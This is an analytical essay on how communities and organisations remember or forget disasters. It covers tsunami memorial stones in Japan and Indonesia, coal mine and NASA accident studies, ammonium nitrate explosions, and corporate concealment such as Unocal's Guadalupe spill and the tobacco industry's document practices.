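These surveys included only survivors. Suppose that 100 people knew about the 1933 tsunami and 100 did not, and that 70 of the first group and 40 of the second evacuated. If everyone who evacuated lived and half of those who stayed died, 82% of the survivors in the first group and 57% in the second would say they had evacuated. The survey would therefore overstate evacuation in both groups.

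The odds ratio in this example is 3.5 with or without the dead, because the tsunami killed the same share of those who stayed in each group. It would be wrong if the chance of dying among those who stayed depended on what they knew. For example, some people may have stayed at home because they had heard that the 1933 tsunami stopped short of their house. If they died more often than others who stayed, the survey would miss cases in which knowledge did harm, and knowing about 1933 would look more useful than it was.

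The respondents were also recalling what they had known and done more than five years earlier, and someone who escaped may be more inclined to remember having known about the danger.

### Stones that only mark a height

Metoki objects that the Rikuzentakata survey was a poor test of the stones because only 31 of its 357 respondents lived in the two districts with several stones. He instead studied Massaki, where 18 of the 28 high-water stones still stand. In 2022 he sent a questionnaire to all 1,292 households and received 730 usable replies.

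The stones showed no greater effect. Of the 671 people who had lived in Massaki in 2011, six said they had headed for a stone, while 284 said they had headed for high ground. When asked why they expected a tsunami, 58% said they just felt one would come, and 5% mentioned stones or traditional stories. Metoki suggests that years of living among the stones may have shaped this intuition without people noticing. This is possible, but his survey could not detect such an influence.

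On average, respondents knew about two of the 18 stones, usually those in their own neighbourhood or the next one. He also asked about a monument at a local temple that explains the stones. In the district around the temple, 83% of respondents knew it existed and a third knew what it said. Across all of Massaki, only 36% knew it existed and 8% knew what it said.

Some replies also describe people using the stones and stories. One respondent remembered an old man running to a stone with his grandchild on his back during the 1960 tsunami. Another had married into a family whose grandmother lost her husband in 1933 and always told them to run up the slope in front of the house after an earthquake. The 2011 tsunami left only the foundations of the house, but the family survived.

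Studying death rates avoids the problem of asking only survivors. Sato's group compared 383 flooded localities in Iwate and Miyagi and found fewer deaths where there were more monuments, after allowing for the height of the tsunami. But places with and without monuments were hard to compare, because few localities without one had faced a very high tsunami and few with one had faced a low one. The apparent benefit disappeared when Makoto Okumura, a member of the group, used propensity score matching, which compares only places that were about equally likely to have a monument given their other characteristics.

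This is a good reason to doubt that simply adding monuments reduces deaths, though it doesn't rule out that some stones saved lives. The count groups together instructions not to build, lists of the dead and marks showing where the water stopped, so one effective stone could easily be lost among many ineffective ones.

### Live accounts, recordings and museums

If families are the main source of what people know, what can replace them when the witnesses have died? Sato and his colleagues ran an experiment on this. Each participant learned about one survivor's experience of the 2011 disaster from the survivor in person, from a trainee storyteller who had not been through it, or from a video, an audio recording or a written text. The researchers tested how much participants remembered accurately straight afterwards, and again without warning eight months later.

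People who had heard only the audio recording remembered a lot in the first test, but after eight months, those who had heard the survivor in person remembered the most. A museum that tested visitors at the exit could therefore choose the wrong format.

Sato's summary does not give the number of participants, so the result's precision is hard to judge. The experiment also measured memory, not evacuation. Still, it suggests that testimony loses something when a trainee or a recording replaces the witness.

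Since 2011, the region has opened many memorial museums. Cahyanti (2025), in *The Moderating Role of Disaster Memorial Facilities*, used protection motivation theory to study Indonesians living on the same coast who had never experienced a tsunami. The theory holds that people protect themselves when they judge a threat to be serious and think they can do something about it. Information about tsunamis affected how serious people thought the threat was, which in turn affected their motivation to evacuate. This pattern differed significantly between people who had visited a memorial museum and those who had not, and Cahyanti concludes that visits tend to motivate people to leave promptly.

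However, people who already take tsunamis seriously may be more likely to choose to visit a museum. Motivation also doesn't reliably predict what someone will do in an actual earthquake. A stronger test would offer museum visits to a random half of a group and record who attended an evacuation drill some months later.

### The smong tradition of Simeulue

The most famous case of a story that saved lives comes from Simeulue, an Indonesian island off Sumatra. After a tsunami devastated the island in 1907, the islanders passed down the lesson in stories and verse, using their own word for tsunami, *smong*. One version of the verse describes a strong earthquake, then the sea drawing back, and tells listeners to hurry to higher ground. In December 2004, an earthquake began about 60 kilometres from the island and set off the Indian Ocean tsunami. The islanders ran uphill, and only seven of about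 78,000 are usually reported to have died.

Seven deaths among 78,000 islanders is a rate of about one in 11,000, but this understates the danger because the 78,000 include people who lived out of the water's reach. The same mistake made death rates for the 2011 tsunami look too low, according to *An Analysis of Fatality Ratios and the Factors That Affected Human Fatalities*. If only a tenth of the islanders lived within reach, the rate would be about one in 1,100, which is still remarkably low. The claim that the 1907 tsunami killed 70% of the population is harder to believe for the whole island, since nearly everyone would have had to live by the shore.

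The verse may not fully explain why people survived. Running uphill works only if a hill is close enough to reach, so people on a hilly island have an advantage over those in a city on a plain. The waves may also have been lower than on other coasts. The earthquake was close enough for the shaking itself to serve as a warning, though being so close also left people little time to escape.

Comparing neighbouring communities helps to separate the effects of memory from those of geography. According to the same analysis, indigenous communities on Simeulue and on the Andaman and Nicobar Islands had much lower death rates in 2004 than other communities in the same areas. The first study to measure such a difference came after the 2007 tsunami in the Solomon Islands. In long-established villages there, elders led people inland when the ground shook and the sea drew back, and less than 1% of the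 population died. Most of those deaths were in one village, where the water rose twice as high as anywhere else.

About 4% of people died in villages founded by migrants from Kiribati, who had arrived between 1955 and 1962, after the last large tsunami in the area. Many of their children went to explore the exposed reef and drowned when the water returned. The migrants may also have settled on lower or more exposed land, which would explain part of the gap, but it cannot explain why children walked towards the sea when people in other villages ran from it.

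Even people who know the story of a past disaster need a sign that it may be happening again. In 1896, the earthquake off the Sanriku coast shook the ground only slightly, and the tsunami killed up to 80% of people in some settlements. In 1933, the shaking was strong, and fewer than 10% died, even though it was the middle of the night. The analysis attributes the lower death rate to both the shaking and the memory of 1896. Their effects are hard to separate because a strong earthquake is a warning only to someone who knows that a tsunami may follow.

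### Instructions, retelling and the moment of decision

The warnings that worked best told people what to do. Aneyoshi's stone marks a line below which nobody should build, the *smong* verse tells people when to run, and the grandmother in Massaki named a particular slope. People who know only that a disaster happened have to work out what to do themselves. The founders of Czech villages may have done this when they moved uphill after a flood, but they didn't move far enough. Instructions can still fail, as they did at Nakazawahama and Kesennuma, and nobody has compared enough stones to know how much the wording matters.

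Few of the stones that people visit carry instructions. In August 2023, Metoki checked 250 monuments during Obon, the festival when Japanese families honour their dead. He found offerings clearly left for that year's festival at 42 of them. Only eight were of the type that records the disaster and often gives advice, and none simply marked how far the water had come. The rest were mostly memorials to the dead. One resident told him she did not really know what the stone was about, but prayed there because the inscription said it was a memorial.

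A community can use a yearly occasion to pass on a warning. At Yagi, a coastal district in the town of Hirono, the fire brigade leads a yearly ceremony at the tsunami monument, and residents used to hold an evacuation drill on the same day. In Yoshihama, the village that moved uphill after the 1896 tsunami, descendants of the mayor who promoted the move hang up a picture every Obon of his relatives who died in that tsunami, and 30 to 40 households call to pay their respects. Calling on relatives at Obon is customary there, so visitors see the picture every year without coming specially to learn about tsunamis.

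Hirono had no deaths in 2011, and Yoshihama had very few casualties. But Metoki chose these places because they had done well, and others with similar customs may have done badly. He also argues that none of them relied on memory alone. Such customs can easily weaken. At the Yagi ceremony, 40 to 50 residents used to come on their own initiative, and now only about ten do.

A warning also has to reach people when they are making the decision. Aneyoshi's stone is on the road down to the harbour, so anyone thinking of building there would pass it. The earthquake itself reminds people of the *smong* verse, wherever they are. A warning in an archive has neither advantage, and a record of an AI failure will do little good unless someone retrieves it before approving the next release.

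Pupils at the high school in Yamada, another town in Iwate, study the town's 14 tsunami monuments and guide residents round them by bus. On one route, the group then walks from the stones to the current evacuation site, so people see that they would need to go higher than the stones to be safe. Ten people took the tour in September 2024.

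## How long companies stay safer after an accident

The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz thought that companies forget accidents, although a company should find it easier than a village to remember one because it can keep files, train its staff and order them to follow new rules. In *Lessons from Disaster* (1993), he argued that organisations have no memory, and that the people who do remember eventually move on. He wrote that industrial accidents happen "because we do not use the knowledge that is available", as Wood, Koutelos and colleagues recount in *Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* (2022).

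In *From Black Books to Learning*, the engineer Phil Eames recalls that when he joined a chemical site in the 1980s, he had to read its Black Book, a set of reports on the site's worst incidents since the 1930s, with photographs and the names of the dead. Years later, when he was the company's safety manager, he and his colleagues compared the reports and found that quite similar events had recurred every 10 to 15 years, roughly as long as a generation of production staff stayed. A handful of incidents over 60 years could fall into such a pattern by chance, but similar accidents did recur even though the site had a good record of earlier ones.

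Kletz claimed that companies become less careful again some time after an accident, and that this happens because staff leave. Statistics can help to test both claims.

### Fatal accidents in American coal mines

Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, studied 938 fatal incidents at 20,864 American coal mines between 1983 and 2006. According to a summary by his university, BYU, another fatal accident at the same mine was about 85% less likely than usual in the two years after the first. The effect then faded and was gone about five years after the accident. A minor accident made a fatal one 7% less likely, but only for a year. A fatal accident at one mine also lowered the risk at any other American mine by 2.5 to 3%.

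These percentages apply to a small risk. The average mine had a 0.4% chance of a fatal accident each year, or one every 250 years.

| | Yearly chance of a fatal accident | Equivalent to one every |
|---|---|---|
| Average mine | 0.40% | 250 years |
| Same mine, first two years after a fatal accident | 0.06% | 1,700 years |
| Same mine, first year after a minor accident | 0.37% | 270 years |
| Other mines after a fatal accident | 0.39% | 257 years |

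If the effect fades evenly between the second and fifth years, the chance of another fatal accident within five years falls from 2% to about 0.8%. That prevents one repeat accident for roughly every 84 mines that have had a fatal one.

The effect on other mines would prevent far more accidents in total, even though it looks negligible. There were about 39 fatal accidents a year across the country, so a 3% reduction would prevent about one a year. This estimate is hard to take literally, because the effects of 39 accidents a year would overlap and coal mining was becoming safer over the long run for other reasons. According to BYU, the effect on other mines grew stronger after three or four years, probably because of tighter regulation.

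### Luck, inspections and cost

Some apparent improvements after an accident are regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose a mine has a 0.4% risk of a fatal accident each year and has one through bad luck. The next year will almost certainly be better, even though the risk is still 0.4%. Regression to the mean therefore can't explain Madsen's finding that the risk itself fell to 0.06% and then rose again.

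Overestimating a mine's usual risk could still make the years after an accident look safer than they were. A mine with one fatal accident in 24 years might seem to have a yearly risk of about 4%, ten times the average, so any year without a fatal accident would look like an improvement. But this error would affect all later years without one, so it doesn't explain why the benefit disappeared after five years.

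A bigger worry is that there were few repeat accidents to count. If every mine had the average risk, only seven or eight of the 938 accidents would normally have been followed by another at the same mine within two years, and an 85% reduction would leave about one. But some mines are much larger or more dangerous than others. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) covered 27,446 American mines of all kinds from 2000 to 2012. Of these, 69 had fatal accidents in more than one year, compared with about eight if all mines had been equally dangerous. Madsen's data therefore probably contain more repeat accidents than the average risk suggests, but the 85% figure is still likely to be imprecise.

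Extra government inspections might also explain the improvement. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) found that inspections at a mine rose by 31% in the year after a death there. In the second year, the rate of less severe accidents fell by 14%, but the rates of severe accidents and deaths did not change significantly. This makes it less likely that extra inspections alone could cut fatal accidents by 85%. It also casts doubt on the 85% itself, because if that figure were right, deaths should have fallen sharply whatever the cause. However, the study covered a later period and only underground mines, and deaths are so rare that it may have missed a real fall.

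*Regulation Enforcement* (Gmeiner and Gmeiner, 2022) found that raising penalties for violations did not make mines safer on its own, but mines had significantly fewer accidents when inspections also became more frequent. Madsen's data could not show definitively why mines became safer, but enforcement is probably part of the reason.

At nearby mines, the effects of a disaster are easier to separate from those of enforcement. Gowrisankaran and colleagues studied mines in the same state as a disaster that killed at least five people. Inspections at these mines did not increase significantly, but the rate of less severe accidents per hour worked was 18% lower in the second year after the disaster. Deaths per hour fell by 80%, although this is probably an overestimate because deaths were also unusually low in some quarters before the disaster. The researchers found no effect on accidents beyond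 two years.

Extra care was expensive. Output per hour at these mines fell by 11% in the second year, which the researchers estimate cost at least $4.84 for every hour worked. They valued the reduction in deaths and injuries at only $1.93. A mine owner who returned to the old pace could therefore have remembered the disaster but decided that the extra safety was too expensive. The researchers valued a miner's life at $6.5 million, and the costs and benefits would balance only at about $18 million. The owner bears the loss in this calculation, while the benefit goes mostly to the miners, who might have chosen differently.

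Minor accidents are harder to interpret. Madsen found that they made a fatal accident slightly less likely for a year, whereas Yorio and Moore found that mines with more injuries in one year were more likely to have a fatal accident in the next. Hours worked explained much of that link, but each permanently disabling injury still raised the odds of a fatal accident by 37% after adjusting for hours and other incidents. Both studies could be right, because a badly run mine has more accidents of every kind, and each one may still make people there a little more careful for a while.

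### Learning from failed rocket launches

Madsen later studied rocket launches with Vinit Desai. They found that organisations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and lost the knowledge from failures more slowly, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). This is plausible, because people investigate a failure and write down what they learn far more thoroughly than they would after a routine launch. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

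However, the usual statistical method in this field can find learning where there is none. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, describe a typical model like this:

Failure = *α* + *β*₁ × (successes so far) + *β*₂ × (failures so far) + error

If *β*₂ is negative, past failures seem to make the next one less likely. Bennett and Snyder fitted the model to 1,000 simulated attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. In their example, each past failure appeared to lower the chance of another by three percentage points, and the result was statistically significant.

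The reason is clear when the attempts are grouped by how many failures came before them. The first group runs up to and includes the first failure, the second runs up to the second failure, and so on. Nearly every group is a run of successes that ends in a failure, so the failure comes when the count of successes is highest. The model therefore estimates that successes make failure more likely. Because failures are not becoming more common overall, the model offsets this by estimating that past failures make failure less likely. A second problem made results in the simulations look significant almost half the time, instead of the 5% expected.

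Bennett and Snyder list Madsen and Desai's rocket study as an example of a study with a similar model. They did not rerun it, and they acknowledge that other controls can reduce the problem. But when they applied a better method to liver transplants, they found no direct evidence of learning from failed operations. In some versions of the analysis, one failure made another more likely. The rocket result is therefore less certain than it first appeared. The coal mine study is not among their examples, and their criticism would not obviously explain an effect that disappears after five years.

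### Why the caution fades

Madsen suggested, like Kletz, that staff take their memories with them when they leave. About 37% of mining employees leave each year. If everyone is equally likely to leave, 40% of those present at an accident will still be at the mine after two years, and 10% after five. This fits with the effect disappearing after five years, but not with its strength in the first two, by the end of which more than half of the witnesses would have left. Perhaps new recruits leave most often, and the miners who remain teach their replacements. A better test would be whether mines with low turnover stay safer for longer. Gallagher ran a similar test on migration and flood insurance and found no significant difference.

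People who stay at a company can forget too. Barry Throness interviewed employees of his own company about major incidents in its safety database. According to AIChE's *How to Communicate Accidents*, hardly anyone remembered an incident after three years, except those directly involved or responsible for the corrective work. This was true even when the company had written about the incident extensively and redesigned its training. Throness studied only one company, and some of the people he interviewed may have joined after the incidents. Employees can also follow a new procedure without remembering the accident that led to it. Even so, the finding suggests Kletz was too optimistic about people's memories.

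A third explanation is that managers remember the accident but turn their attention to other things. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed this idea from NASA's two shuttle accidents and then tested it on drug companies. A serious error makes a company concentrate on safety at the expense of innovation or efficiency. As the effect weakens, the company returns to its other goals, which eventually leads to another error.

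Polidoro's *Never Again… Until Next Time* describes a study of 146 drug companies, a third of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. Afterwards, those companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles on new clinical trials. Polidoro lists staff turnover, reorganisation and new leadership as causes of forgetting, but considers complacency the most common.

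Testing the theory on a different industry was sensible because the shuttle accidents had inspired it, so they could not be independent evidence for it. But patents and clinical trials show what a company is working on, not how safe its drugs are. A company might also run more trials because a regulator demands them. And eight years is a short time to observe companies learn, forget and learn again.

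On this account, a company that avoids accidents also loses the reminders that keep it careful. Liu and Triantis built this into a simulation in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, in which companies that paid more attention to safety had fewer errors and so learned less from failure. Near misses could teach them instead. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, a research review by Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), describes a study in which banks learned more from other banks' near failures than from their actual failures. A bank that fails disappears and people forget it, while one that recovers can explain how it did so.

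### Ammonium nitrate explosions

Ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, is stable under ordinary conditions, but it can explode if someone sets off a charge in it or if it gets hot while contaminated or confined. It has caused a series of disasters over a century. What people knew beforehand varied greatly between these disasters, although people often cite them together as proof that industry does not learn.

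At Oppau in Germany in 1921, workers used small explosive charges to loosen a hardened heap of fertiliser. They had done this thousands of times, and people at the plant believed that the mixture of ammonium nitrate and ammonium sulphate could not explode. It exploded and killed more than 500 people. Two months earlier, blasting had set off ammonium nitrate in railway wagons at Kriewald, also in Germany, and killed 19. The people at Oppau had a recent warning, but their own long experience seemed to contradict it.

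In 1947, a ship carrying over 2,000 tonnes of ammonium nitrate caught fire at Texas City. The crew closed the hatches and let in steam, hoping to smother the fire without spoiling the cargo. This could not work, because ammonium nitrate supplies its own oxygen. The ship exploded, killing nearly 600 people. Chemists and the military knew that ammonium nitrate could explode, but the men on the dock thought of it as fertiliser.

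The factory in Toulouse that exploded in 2001 made ammonium nitrate, so its owners knew about the hazard. The explosion killed 31 people. It started in a building for rejected product, which got less attention than the main production line. Official investigators blamed accidental contamination with a chlorine compound, which the company disputed.

In 2013, a fire at a fertiliser depot in the small town of West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders. Wood and colleagues list it among recent accidents in which companies failed to apply publicly available lessons. Here the lessons were about contamination and about detecting and controlling fires near ammonium nitrate. Either nobody at the depot knew of them, or nobody there was persuaded to spend money on applying them.

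Beirut's port had stored about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate for nearly six years when the chemical exploded in August 2020, killing more than 200 people. The authorities had not forgotten it and had the power to remove it, but none of them did. Customs officials had written to judges several times asking to get rid of it, and a security agency had warned the president and prime minister a few weeks before the explosion.

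Staff turnover explains little here, because none of these sites had suffered the earlier explosions. They would have had to learn from other organisations, often in other countries. Companies and governments have built accident databases to help. The European Union has required companies to report major chemical accidents since 1982, and France, Germany and Japan have their own databases. But Wood and colleagues point out that the databases categorise accidents differently, often use only one language, and mostly record technical causes. A report that lists only a failed seal as the cause of a leak doesn't show whether the company had been neglecting maintenance.

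Staff may be unable to find a useful record even within their own organisation. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI's computers could search only for single words, so an agent could not have looked up "flight schools" to see whether colleagues had reported other suspects there (Cooke, *Learning from Incidents*, 2003). Cooke argues that organisations often have reports of earlier incidents but fail to combine them and get them to the people who need them.

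### Challenger and Columbia

NASA had good records of the problems that destroyed two of its space shuttles. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986 because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather, and all seven crew members died. Engineers had found damage to these seals after several earlier flights. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them after NASA objected, and the officials who made the final decision never heard about this advice.

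The sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how NASA came to accept the damage in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She calls the process the "normalization of deviance", meaning that people gradually come to treat a departure from the standard as normal because nothing terrible has happened. The original design assumed that hot gas would not damage the seals. When it did, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and approved the next flight. The shuttle came back, so they could describe that amount of damage as within their experience. When they later found worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

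Vaughan argued that the people involved were mostly following NASA's procedures, and that each decision seemed reasonable to them at the time. She wrote that NASA's culture "provided a way of seeing that was simultaneously a way of ..." (quoted in ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents*, 2015). Better records would not have solved this problem, because NASA used its record of damaged seals as evidence that the shuttle could fly safely with them.

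Dahlin and colleagues use the term "spurious success" for a good result that happens to come from a faulty process. Dahlin told Copenhagen Business School that people tend to assume nobody made a mistake if things turned out well.

Much the same thing happened with Columbia. Insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch in January 2003 and made a hole in the wing, and the shuttle disintegrated on its way back on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The design rules did not allow foam to hit the shuttle, but foam had hit it on many flights, and NASA had come to treat the strikes mainly as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request.

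After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint in the boosters, which never failed again. Organisational researchers call this single-loop learning, in which people correct the specific fault. In double-loop learning, they also question the assumptions and policies that allowed the fault to persist. In an example from Wood and colleagues, a company whose pipe breaks can just fix the pipe, or it can also ask whether its cuts to the maintenance budget were to blame. After fixing the joint, NASA's managers still treated a safe return as evidence that a known fault was acceptable.

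The 17 years between the Challenger and Columbia accidents are weak evidence of how long NASA remembered the first. The shuttle flew 87 times between them without a disaster. It had two disasters in its first 113 flights, a rate of about 1.8%. Even if the risk had been 1.8% on every flight, there would have been about a one in five chance of 87 safe flights in a row. So NASA might have become much safer and then careless again, or it might hardly have changed.

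### What the famous cases leave out

People study these disasters because somebody failed to use a warning, so fertiliser depots that took the warning seriously and never exploded get little attention. Suppose that 1,000 depots know about the danger and 900 of them take precautions. If 1 in 100 careless depots explodes, but only 1 in 10,000 careful ones, then over 90% of explosions will happen at depots that ignored the lesson, even though 90% of depots followed it. Someone who read only about the explosions would wrongly conclude that hardly any companies learn.

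In hindsight, everyone knows that the important warning before a shuttle crash was the one about the seals or the foam. Before the launch, that warning was about one of many known problems, most of which never caused an accident. Wood and colleagues also warn that investigators tend to find whatever they are looking for. According to Dahlin and colleagues, investigators had attributed 70–80% of industrial accidents to operator error, but a re-examination found that operators had caused only 30–40% of them.

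A failed SpaceX launch shows how hard it is to judge these cases fairly. On the third flight of the company's Falcon 1 rocket, the first stage ran into the second shortly after they separated. An Atlas and a Thor missile had failed in much the same way about 40 years earlier, according to The Space Review. The Falcon 1 stages collided because a new engine kept pushing slightly after it shut down. To learn from the earlier failures, SpaceX's engineers would have had to realise that their new design made an old problem on other organisations' rockets relevant again. The Space Review adds that SpaceX did learn some lessons that larger companies had missed.

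Case studies are the best evidence of how a warning gets lost between the person who knows about it and the person who decides, but they can't show how often this happens. The coal mine statistics are better for that because they include mines where nothing went wrong. They suggest that companies do learn from accidents, but that the learning doesn't last long.

### Industries that keep getting safer

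Many industries have had lasting falls in their accident rates, which could not have happened if every company returned to its old habits within five years. By 2013, the death rate of American coal miners was about 4% of its level in 1900, according to Gowrisankaran and colleagues. That is an average fall of nearly 3% a year. A fall of that size is hard to notice from one year to the next, but it halves the death rate about every 25 years, whereas an 85% reduction that disappears after five years makes no difference in the long run.

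Transport has improved too. Dahlin and colleagues report that over 25 years, the risk of dying in a car accident fell by 50% and the risk of train accidents by 70%. Commercial airlines have also had fewer fatal accidents per flight for decades. Studies in the review found that airlines learned from other airlines' accidents as well as their own, and learned more from accidents with complex causes, which are harder to blame on the pilot alone. Airlines also benefit from shared systems for reporting incidents. Hospitals have done much worse. Estimates of the risk of dying from a hospital error rose by 350%. New definitions and better measurement explain part of the rise, but the reviewers see little or no sign of improvement.

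Some of the progress had causes other than learning from accidents. Coal mining moved partly from underground to the surface, where it is less dangerous, and machines replaced many miners. But these trends show that a company can become permanently safer even if its employees forget. ESReDA replies to Kletz that organisations also store knowledge in their equipment, design rules and procedures. A miner doesn't need to know about past explosions to benefit from better ventilation. This could explain how individual mines lost their extra caution within five years while the industry kept getting safer. Nobody has measured how much of the improvement came from this.

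Simple rules can also outlast the people who made them. Staff at Eames's chemical site learned five rules for handling its main toxic material: keep it pure, dry, acidic, cool and moving. He could still recite them more than 30 years later, and engineers elsewhere heard about them at industry conferences and adopted them.

A rule or piece of equipment is vulnerable, however, if nobody remembers what it is for. An engineer who finds an apparently useless valve may remove it to save money, just as a newcomer to Yoshihama might build a house on the rice paddies. Eames therefore recommends that design guides and procedures give the reason for each requirement and mention the incident that led to it.

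## How companies and governments help disasters to be forgotten

A company can gain a great deal if its customers, neighbours and regulators forget an accident, unlike an engineer who has forgotten the accident behind a valve and removes it without knowing its purpose. HealthSouth, an American chain of rehabilitation hospitals, had a serious accounting scandal in 2003. Its new managers took the former chief executive's name off the conference centre, removed all traces of him from the website and closed the company museum. *On the Forgetting of Corporate Irresponsibility* (Mena, Rintamäki et al., 2016) uses the case to introduce a theory of forgetting work, and remarks that hardly anyone seemed to remember the scandal by then.

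### A theory of forgetting work

The theory starts with an event in which a company harms people, such as a factory collapse or a spill. How people first remember it depends on how much harm they think it did, how much attention it gets and whom they blame. If the harm is serious and the blame fairly clear, a community forms around the memory. This community can include victims' families, campaigners, journalists, regulators, employees and the company itself. Most members are passive, but a few "rememberers" keep bringing the event up. The community relies on the memory traces it produces, such as reports, anniversaries and stories, to keep the memory alive.

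The memory would fade in any case. Forgetting work speeds this up, and Mena and colleagues distinguish three forms of it.

| Form | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating | First impressions of the harm and who is to blame | In 2013, after horse meat turned up in British products sold as beef, a large grocer advertised that it was safe to eat. This was true, but it drew attention away from the deception. |
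| Silencing | People who keep the memory alive | Nestlé hired a security firm to infiltrate a campaign group. |
| Undermining | Memory traces | During redevelopment, a company removed monuments to workers killed at Australian steelworks. |

A company can destroy a trace, as HealthSouth did, or make it hard to reach. It can also distort what the trace means or replace it with a more convenient one. Cadbury's museum and company history, for example, leave out the slave labour once used to grow its cocoa.

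Mena and colleagues expect forgetting work to succeed more easily when the harm seemed small, few people noticed and nobody was clearly to blame. They expect the same when the people trying to preserve the memory are poorly organised or willing to compromise with the company, and when traces of the event are few, scattered or contradictory. They also expect an accident that resembles many others in its industry to be easier to forget than a unique one, because people can treat it as an industry problem.

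Mena and colleagues also expect people to forget an event sooner if the company quickly accepts full responsibility, asks for forgiveness and makes real changes. But in that case people may have good reason to move on. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether forgiveness makes people forget the event or only makes them less angry about it.

The theory is plausible, but it rests on examples, some of them thin, and nobody has measured the effect. The paper states that managers in Bangladesh's garment industry "actively" forgot several factory collapses and a fire before the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013, but it doesn't describe anything they did to forget them. The definition of forgetting work is also broad. The work need not be coordinated or even intentional, so almost any advertising campaign or reorganisation after an accident could count. A proper test would compare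 similar accidents, some followed by confidential settlements or destroyed files and some not, and measure how many people still knew about each one years later.

### The oil spill under the Guadalupe Dunes

The Guadalupe oil field lies under sand dunes on the coast of San Luis Obispo County, California. From 1953, the oil company Unocal thinned the heavy crude there with diluent, a liquid similar to diesel. The pipes corroded and leaked. Beamish (2001), in *Environmental Hazard and Institutional Betrayal*, estimates that up to 20 million gallons escaped over 38 years, and calls the leak the largest oil spill in American history. The California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Guadalupe Oil Field* puts the figure at 12 million gallons. Both figures are higher than the 11 million gallons that the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled off Alaska in 1989.

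Even 20 million gallons averages only about 1,400 gallons a day, and is less than 2% of the 1.2 billion gallons of diluent that the company said it had used at the field (Los Angeles Times, 1994). There was no single dramatic day to remember, and the diluent stayed mostly out of sight in dry seasons.

Workers kept quiet about the leaks for nearly forty years. Mena and colleagues, drawing on an article by Beamish, report that the workers feared punishment and that the subject had become taboo at the site. Managers repeatedly told journalists there was no spill. Residents had long complained of an oily fluid on the beaches, but Unocal did not report the spills until 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times.

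Searches of Unocal's files showed that the company had known of several releases and never reported them to a regulator, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Incident Specific Preparedness Review (ISPR) of the Response to the Oil Spill* (1995). In 1992, state investigators said in a search warrant application that they had evidence of attempts to cover up leaks since 1978, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. The following June, the authorities took 68 boxes of documents from Unocal's offices. The company denied any improper action and said it was cooperating, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993).

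In March 1994, Unocal pleaded no contest to three criminal charges and paid $1.5 million in fines, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *California Pipelines Facing Tougher Spill Reporting Scrutiny*. The state then sued for much larger civil penalties. Some residents told Beamish that prosecutors had missed a legal deadline by a day or two and suspected the state of protecting the company.

Deliberate concealment explains only part of the silence. Beamish's *Silent Spill* describes how oil workers, visiting regulators and people on the beach all knew about the leaked petroleum but had come to see its smell and sheen as normal. NASA's engineers similarly came to accept damaged seals on the space shuttle. Fear of punishment can explain why a worker did not call a journalist, but not why a regulator who smelled petroleum did nothing. Forgetting is also an odd word for the result, because most people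 outside the oil field had never heard of the leaks.

The case also goes against Mena and colleagues' prediction that people forget an accident more easily when there are many similar ones. Unocal had other spills in the same county, including 6,000 gallons of crude oil near a popular beach in 1992 and about 400,000 gallons of petroleum under the small resort of Avila Beach. Local reporters listed them together and revived the story of a 1926 fire at one of the company's storage sites. Beamish argues that this made people notice the Guadalupe spill, which they could hardly see. The main local newspaper ran 162 stories about Guadalupe between 1990 and mid-1997, more than 80% of them after 1993. Repeated accidents at one company may give it a bad reputation, rather than diluting the blame as similar accidents at many companies might.

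### Why tobacco companies kept the evidence

In December 1953, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. New research had linked smoking to lung cancer, and cigarette sales were falling. With help from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, they agreed on a joint response. A few weeks later, they published a statement in 448 newspapers saying that they believed their products were not harmful and that they would support research into smoking and health. They also sent a booklet about the "controversy" to 176,000 doctors.

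*Remembering to Forget* (Coraiola and Derry, 2020) traces this strategy through the companies' papers up to 2000. The companies soon had good evidence that the research was right. Three British tobacco scientists who visited North America in 1958 reported that all but one of the people they spoke to believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1961, a research firm told the cigarette maker Liggett & Myers that tobacco contained cancer-causing materials. An employee of another company, Brown & Williamson, wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product".

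As more people sued tobacco companies, lawyers took charge of the files. In 1970, a lawyer warned Brown & Williamson that documents containing admissions that cigarettes caused cancer would probably be fatal to its defence in court. That year, R.J. Reynolds closed a laboratory that experimented on mice, dismissed the staff and had its legal department collect their notebooks. Companies also shredded documents on a schedule and made employees sign confidentiality agreements. They sent some papers abroad and tried to withhold others by claiming attorney–client privilege, the rule that keeps a client's communications with a lawyer out of court.

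Tobacco companies also planned to create records they could cite later. In 1980, a Brown & Williamson lawyer suggested that its parent company start advising customers to smoke in moderation. If the company later lost its legal protection, it could point out that it had been giving this advice since 1980. From 1987, the industry recruited historians to support its case in court. Some argued that everyone had always known smoking was dangerous, so smokers had only themselves to blame. Others argued that doctors had long had honest doubts, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the public had always known.

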